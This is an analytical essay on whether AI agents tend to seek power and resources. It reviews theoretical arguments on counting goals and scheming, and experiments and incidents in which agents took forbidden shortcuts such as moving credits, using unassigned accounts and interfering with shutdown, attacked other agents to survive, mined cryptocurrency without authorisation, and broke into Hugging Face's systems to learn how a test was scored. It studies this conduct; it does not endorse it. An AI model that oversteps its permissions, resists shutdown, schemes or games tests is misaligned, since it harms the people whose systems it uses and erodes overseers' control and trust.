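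Gallow gives two reasons to doubt that the biases he found in agents with random desires would lead them to remove people. First, a future without humans might contain fewer choices. Second, a plan that ends in human extinction might depend heavily on how people react, which is hard to predict, so it could leave more to chance than the alternatives.

Neither reason provides much protection. An agent would rather not face some of the decisions people force on it, such as how to respond to a lawsuit. If it were almost certain to win, people's reactions would also add little uncertainty. But people can offer an agent options it would not otherwise have, such as buying goods it doesn't know how to make. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's comparison between trading and taking should include the loss of those options. How much that loss matters depends on how soon the agent could replace what people do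 for it.

An agent can also lose opportunities to trade because it is able to take things, for the same reason that the machinery hurt the firm. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to let an AI system run her warehouse. If it does the job, both gain 2, and if she refuses, both get 0. She gives the job to a system that can't steal the stock. A system that can steal it would gain 3 by doing so, and she would lose 1. She expects that system to steal, so she refuses, and it gets 0.

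Such a system would benefit from verifiably giving up its ability to steal, which would also make her safer. It would gain even more by hiding that ability, because it could then get the job and steal the stock. Her safety may therefore depend on whether she can inspect the system.

Other people's reactions can also protect someone who has already let an agent into her warehouse. An agent that trades with ten owners might gain 2 a year from each deal, and 3 from stealing from one of the owners. If all ten responded to the theft by refusing to deal with it for a year, it would lose 20. This protection works only while the owners control something the agent needs and can't take. An agent that could seize all ten warehouses and run them without help wouldn't need the owners' consent.

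## Whether trained AI systems seek resources

The theorems about random goals treat all rearrangements of an agent's values alike. Real systems get their goals from training, so the theorems predict their behaviour only if training leaves those goals close to random in the ways that matter. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether it does. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments with language-model agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act over many steps. In some of these experiments, the agents could take money, compute or access that nobody had given them.

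### Thorstad's shutdown-seeking agent

Thorstad objects that we can learn little about how an agent will behave from facts about rearranged goals. He imagines an agent in Turner and colleagues' two-room environment that assigns a value of 3 to being off (Off), 2 to each of L1 and L2, 1 to each of R1 and R2, and 0 to everything else. This agent shuts itself down because it can get at most 2 per step in either room. If we swap the values of Off and R2, a patient agent goes right instead. If we swap the values of Off and L1, it goes left.

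For an agent that cares only about its long-run average, staying on is better under about 72% of the ways to assign these eight values to the eight states, shutting down is better under about 19%, and the two tie under the rest. But the agent's decision depends only on the assignment it actually has.

Thorstad thinks the number of goals that favor avoiding shutdown would matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. In that case, a slightly different design or training environment might have produced an agent that avoids shutdown, and anyone who trained many such agents should expect many of them to avoid it. Turner and colleagues' model doesn't include a training process, so it can't show whether an agent could easily have ended up with one of those goals.

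He doubts it, and compares the agent to himself. If an old lady needs help crossing the street, he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those two values swapped would rob her, but he finds it implausible that he could easily have become that person. Adding the options of blackmailing and murdering her raises the share of rearrangements that rank a crime highest from a half to three quarters, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

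The example is an effective objection to counting, but it doesn't show which goals training will produce. Thorstad also claims that a superintelligent system with imperfect training could reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. This assumes that the system's moral learning would shape what it wants as well as what it knows. Defenders of the argument for catastrophe usually deny this. They hold the *orthogonality thesis*, which Tarsney states roughly as the claim that there is no intrinsic relationship between an agent's intelligence and its final goals.

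Thorstad's evidence comes partly from language models. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. It refused on moral grounds, although the stated goal didn't rule this out. The answer shows that the model understood what people would want, but it is weaker evidence about what a system would do with real tools and a task it couldn't finish honestly.

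Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong goal. In one experiment he cites, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys also came to value keys for their own sake. In an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The extra keys did nothing for the agent, although from the outside it looked as if it was stockpiling a useful resource. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems train on a wider range of situations, and notes that many of the known examples involve very simple systems.

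### Turner's doubts about his own theorems

Turner came to share some of these doubts. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he calls himself an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments" and gives his two theorem papers as examples. He says he misspent thousands of hours proving such theorems because he had accepted a mistaken picture of reinforcement learning.

Turner argues that training a network with rewards need not make it try to maximise reward, or pursue anything else its designers wrote into the reward function, because reward in modern methods mainly controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. A theorem about the best policy for a reward function may therefore not describe any system that training would produce. Turner has since agreed with a critic that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all, although he still thinks the theorems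 reveal something interesting about systems that plan with an internal utility function.

His essay is mostly about *scheming*, in which a system pretends to share people's goals so that it can pursue different goals later. One argument for expecting scheming is that a schemer could have almost any goal and still behave well in training, while an honest system needs a fairly specific goal. On this argument, there are more possible schemers than honest systems, so training will probably produce a schemer.

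Turner answers with an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Suppose researchers train a network on some four-digit addition problems and then test it on new ones. Countless functions give the right answer to every training problem, and nearly all of them give wrong answers to the new ones. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting any new problem right, since there are about 20,000 possible sums. But real networks learn to add, because training favours some functions heavily over others. Counting functions therefore doesn't predict which one training will produce.

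The same applies to counting goals. Even if avoiding shutdown is best for three quarters of possible goals, training might produce one of those goals almost always or almost never. Turner thinks a better argument would have to estimate what share of possible network settings leads to each kind of behaviour, which nobody knows how to do.

Turner says he isn't arguing that alignment is easy, only that one common reason for expecting it to fail is worthless. He also sets aside systems that developers deliberately train to be agentic and autonomous. A reader asked him about systems trained for a very long time on tasks that reward outcomes, until they learn to pursue outcomes in a wide variety of circumstances. He replied that this could be a very bad idea and might well produce agents with broad aims, though he didn't think it would obviously lead to disaster. His essay therefore offers little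 reassurance about systems that developers train to complete long projects on their own.

### What training leaves uncertain

Tarsney argues that if agents with most possible goals tend to seek power, and training controls an agent's goals only imperfectly, then developers shouldn't be *extremely* confident, before they deploy a new agent, that it lacks this tendency. He doesn't claim that the goals of real systems are random or close to it, and he allows that future agents might predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power.

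This partly answers Thorstad. Treating an agent's goal as random can represent what an observer doesn't know, without implying that the agent could easily have turned out differently. But developers chose the training data and watched the system behave, and what they know from this should change their estimate. Tarsney says it is unclear whether unwanted tendencies will be hard to remove reliably.

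Krakovna and Kramar rule out goals that don't fit the agent's behaviour in training, but treat the rest as equally likely. The addition example casts doubt on this because it shows that networks extend what they have learned to new cases in regular ways. But a regular extension can still be wrong, as it was when the agent with the keys extended what it had learned by collecting more keys.

A chance of failure well below Tarsney's 50% may be enough to matter, because the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of systems. If developers train twenty systems and each has an independent 5% chance of seeking power in a dangerous way, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. Systems trained in similar ways would probably succeed or fail together, which would lower that figure. The theorems can't provide an estimate of each system's chance, because they cover agents with random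 goals, so any estimate has to come partly from the behaviour of trained systems.

### What a theft of credits could mean

Suppose an agent's task is to keep a web service running, and it runs short of cloud credits and takes some from another team. It might have taken them because it tends to gather resources whatever its task is, or only as a means to this task. Or it might be repeating a habit from training, such as trying every available tool until the task is done.

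An experimenter can begin to separate these explanations by making the credits useless for the task. An agent that took credits only to complete the task should leave them alone. An agent with a general pull toward resources should still take them if it expects to use them later, and an agent with a habit may take them even if it could never use them.

### Credits, accounts and blocked tasks

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, ran this kind of comparison by giving agents seven office-style tasks on a simulated computer, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team is short of cloud credits, and the agent can move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to submit a job to a cluster of GPUs (the chips used to train AI) before a deadline, and can use a higher-priority account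 that nobody assigned to it. Other shortcuts include making a transfer into a restricted reserve so that an audit passes, overriding a maintenance stop, interfering with a planned shutdown, and leaving hidden notes for later sessions.

They tested ten models from seven developers under eight conditions, with three runs of each combination, for a total of 1,680 runs. The prompt never suggested the shortcut. Agents took it in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The counts by condition, some of which follow from the differences and the total that the paper reports, are:

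| Is the shortcut allowed? | Situation | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Official procedure works | 4 (1.9%) |
| Forbidden | The same, with monitoring | 6 (2.9%) |
| Forbidden | The same, with critical stakes | 4 (1.9%) |
| Forbidden | The same, with critical stakes and an existential framing | 3 (1.4%) |
| Rules are vague | Official procedure works | 14 (6.7%) |
| Permitted | Shortcut helps with the task | 17 (8.1%) |
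| Permitted | Shortcut doesn't help | 1 (0.5%) |
| Forbidden | Official procedure is blocked | 37 (17.6%) |

In the two rows where the shortcut is permitted, agents took it 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't. An agent with a strong general pull towards resources would probably have taken it in both conditions, since no rule prohibited it. The difference is therefore evidence that the agents used the shortcut as a means to complete the task. This evidence is limited because the tasks were short and gave the agents no future in which to use a stockpile. The counts also combine all seven tasks, and only some of the shortcuts involve acquiring a resource.

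Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect. The agents then needed the shortcut to finish the task, and they took it nine times as often as when the official procedure worked. They still didn't take it in more than 80% of these runs, and usually didn't complete the task. Telling them that success was critical made no difference, so the opportunity and need to use the shortcut mattered more than the urgency of the prompt.

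In two runs of the credits task, the agents had tried the official steps and were still 500 credits short. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, broke the rule by transferring credits from another team, but took only the 500 it was missing. It recorded that finance could sort it out later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

The agents' records mostly fit this picture. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had three language models, one of which was also among the ten tested, review the 86 cases. The review found evidence in 83 of them that the agent took the shortcut to complete its task. In 78 of those, the agent's ordinary messages linked the shortcut to the task, and in 74 it had tried the official procedure first. The other three cases look like errors in the automatic scoring. These records can't prove what caused an action, because a model's explanation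 of its actions may be inaccurate.

The models differed greatly in how often they took the shortcut. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, compared with 2.2% for the other eight models combined. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never did, but each had only 168 runs, so their true rates could be as high as about 2%. All ten models faced the same incentives, so the shortcut's usefulness alone can't explain these differences. Training must also affect whether a model will break a rule to finish a task.

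The cases were also unevenly spread across tasks. Three tasks (the transfer of credits, the maintenance stop, and an analysis due before a machine is switched off) account for 73 of the 86 cases. The task with the GPU account was among the other four, which together produced only 13 cases in 960 runs, although an agent that sought compute in general should have found that account attractive.

In a follow-up, the researchers reran the blocked condition with the two Gemini models on those three tasks. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a reminder to report problems instead of breaking rules reduced this to 4 of 18, as did clearly stating the rule for that task or providing an approved way to record that the task was blocked. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded more strongly than Gemini 3 Flash. With the reminder, Pro went from taking the shortcut in 7 of 9 runs to none, and Flash went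 from 6 of 9 to 4.

The samples are small, but they suggest that much of the behaviour came from how the models weighed finishing the task against following a rule. Training could have produced this habit. If it rewards completed tasks and rarely rewards an honest report of failure, a model may learn to treat an unfinished task as worse than breaking a rule. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say their tests can't show whether a model is exploiting a reward it learned in training.

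The agents may also have behaved well because they suspected a test. The researchers found clear signs of this in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

### Worlds where agents run on energy

Any resource an agent takes might serve its task, so the task can hide a general tendency to seek resources. Some experiments therefore give agents no task and place them in a simulated world. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight models in a 30-by-30 grid. An agent spends 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, gains 50 when it reaches an energy source, and dies if it runs out. It can also share energy with other agents, or kill them and take theirs. The prompt describes these rules but sets no goal.

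In one test, two agents start next to each other with 20 units of energy each in a world with no energy sources. If one kills the other, it can roughly double its remaining time, but it can't survive beyond that. The researchers ran the test with the ordinary prompt and again with an added sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked, ordinary prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt |
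|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% |

Five of the eight models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that each model had only about six trials per prompt, so the rates are imprecise.

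Masumori and Ikegami take the drop in GPT-4o's attacks as a sign that its aggression under the ordinary prompt reflected a genuine survival instinct. It is at least as plausible that the model was continuing the kind of story in which a starving character fights for food, and that the extra sentence suggested a different story. Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace the behaviour to survival-oriented reasoning in the human writing that the models learned from. That would make the aggression a trained habit, which a single sentence can switch off in some models.

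The researchers also say that larger models are more aggressive, but their results don't clearly support this, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. A second test points the other way. The researchers told agents to fetch treasure from the far side of a poisoned area and warned that anyone who stepped in the poison would soon die. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went every time. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku went only a third of the time. When the path was safe, every model except GPT-4o mini always went. An agent might also have refused because it expected to die before it reached the treasure, in which case staying alive wouldn't conflict with the task.

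In both tests energy or survival was at stake, so neither shows whether agents gather more than they need. An earlier experiment with a single agent is better evidence. Over 200 steps, GPT-4.1 reached nearly 3,000 units of energy, although moving at every step would have used only 400. The agent had no task or rivals, and the researchers introduced reproduction only in a later experiment, so most of the surplus had no evident use except as insurance.

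Of all the results here, this comes closest to showing a general tendency to seek resources. But that world contained little besides energy sources, so collecting them was the obvious thing to do. The study also had no comparison in which energy was useless, such as a world where agents can't die. If the agents had kept collecting energy there, habit would be the better explanation.

The agents' behaviour also varied once they had plenty of energy. In a world with two rich patches of energy and a limit of 60 agents, those run by GPT-4.1 mini mostly settled down when they had abundant energy and could no longer reproduce, as if their goal could be satisfied. Those run by GPT-4o kept exploring, which might have been a search for more energy or exploration for its own sake.

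In two later projects, agents also need energy to stay active. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes agents that produce, trade and support one another when energy is scarce, without having been given economic instructions. Their trade shows that they can recognise a useful resource and obtain it peacefully, but not that they would seek more than they could use.

*OpenLife* (2026) deployed six agents on the open internet, each with an energy budget that shrank whenever it called a model. As their budgets ran down, the agents saved energy, waited and changed strategy. But the designers had built each agent around keeping itself running and treated an empty budget as death. Human helpers also created accounts and repaired failures, and the agents could find out about the research they were part of. The project therefore shows how agents behave when designers make survival their purpose, but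 not whether they would pursue survival unprompted.

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) studied agents that did not even need energy. They ran on models including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, kept a memory from one cycle to the next, and could send messages to the person running the system. The prompt told them that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. The paper's subtitle refers to "meta-cognitive" patterns, meaning patterns in the agents' thinking about their own thinking. This is a better test of what agents do without a need, but the prompt described them as agents for "continuous exploration" and mentioned no money, energy or compute that they could accumulate. An agent might seek resources only when there are some to take.

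### When the prompt supplies the motive

Other tests measure how models say they would act in invented situations. InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios in six categories, covers behaviour such as hacking, self-replication and avoiding shutdown. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) uses these scenarios to measure how much a short addition to the prompt can change a model's answers. The first addition encourages the model to finish its objective without interruption and keep control of the resources it needs. The second tells it to be transparent, accept being overridden and avoid deception. Another model judges whether each answer shows instrumental convergence, and the researchers subtract the rate with the second addition from the rate with the first.

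This measures how easily a user could push a model in either direction, which matters for misuse, but it is a poor measure of a general tendency to seek resources. If a prompt encourages a model to keep control of resources and the model plans to do so, it may just be following instructions. The judge also counts answers that only propose or endorse such behaviour, and a model may describe a plan that it wouldn't carry out. The paper's examples of such behaviour don't include gathering more resources than a task needs.

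More realistic tests have also found that wording matters. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Mia Hopman and others that gave agents opportunities for self-preservation and resource acquisition. Under realistic conditions the agents rarely schemed, but the rates were highly sensitive to short passages in the prompt encouraging them to act more independently. In other tests, some models often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while solving simple maths problems, but a later analysis attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions.

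The behaviour could still do harm, because users and companies can write such prompts too. But a tendency that depends on a few sentences in the prompt is different from the one in the classic argument, where almost any goal is supposed to produce it.

### Two incidents

Some cases arose outside experiments on resource-seeking. An agent that the Chinese company Alibaba was training reportedly mined cryptocurrency without authorisation. Of the real cases, this one looks most like Omohundro's prediction, because mining uses compute to earn money, and his chess robot seeks both.

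The mining alone doesn't show why the agent did it. If money could help with its training task, the agent may have mined for that purpose. If not, it may have been repeating something from its training text, or trying actions at random, as agents often do in reinforcement learning. The evidence for a general tendency to seek resources would be stronger if the agent had kept the proceeds and later spent them, or had mined in the same way during many unrelated tasks.

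In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be driven mainly by interest in how the test was scored. If that is right, they sought access for the information it could give them, not to keep it for other purposes.

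The agents that intruded on another company's systems, Hugging Face's, were looking for a test's scoring method. They may have wanted it only for that task, since an agent that knows how a test is scored can get a better score. They may also have been following a trained habit, because a system rewarded for high scores may learn to investigate the scoring wherever it can. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could give similar agents a test in which knowing the scoring method can't improve the result, and see whether they still look for it. The difference hardly mattered to Hugging Face, since a goal as narrow as finding a scoring method was enough to lead to the intrusion, without any general desire for resources.
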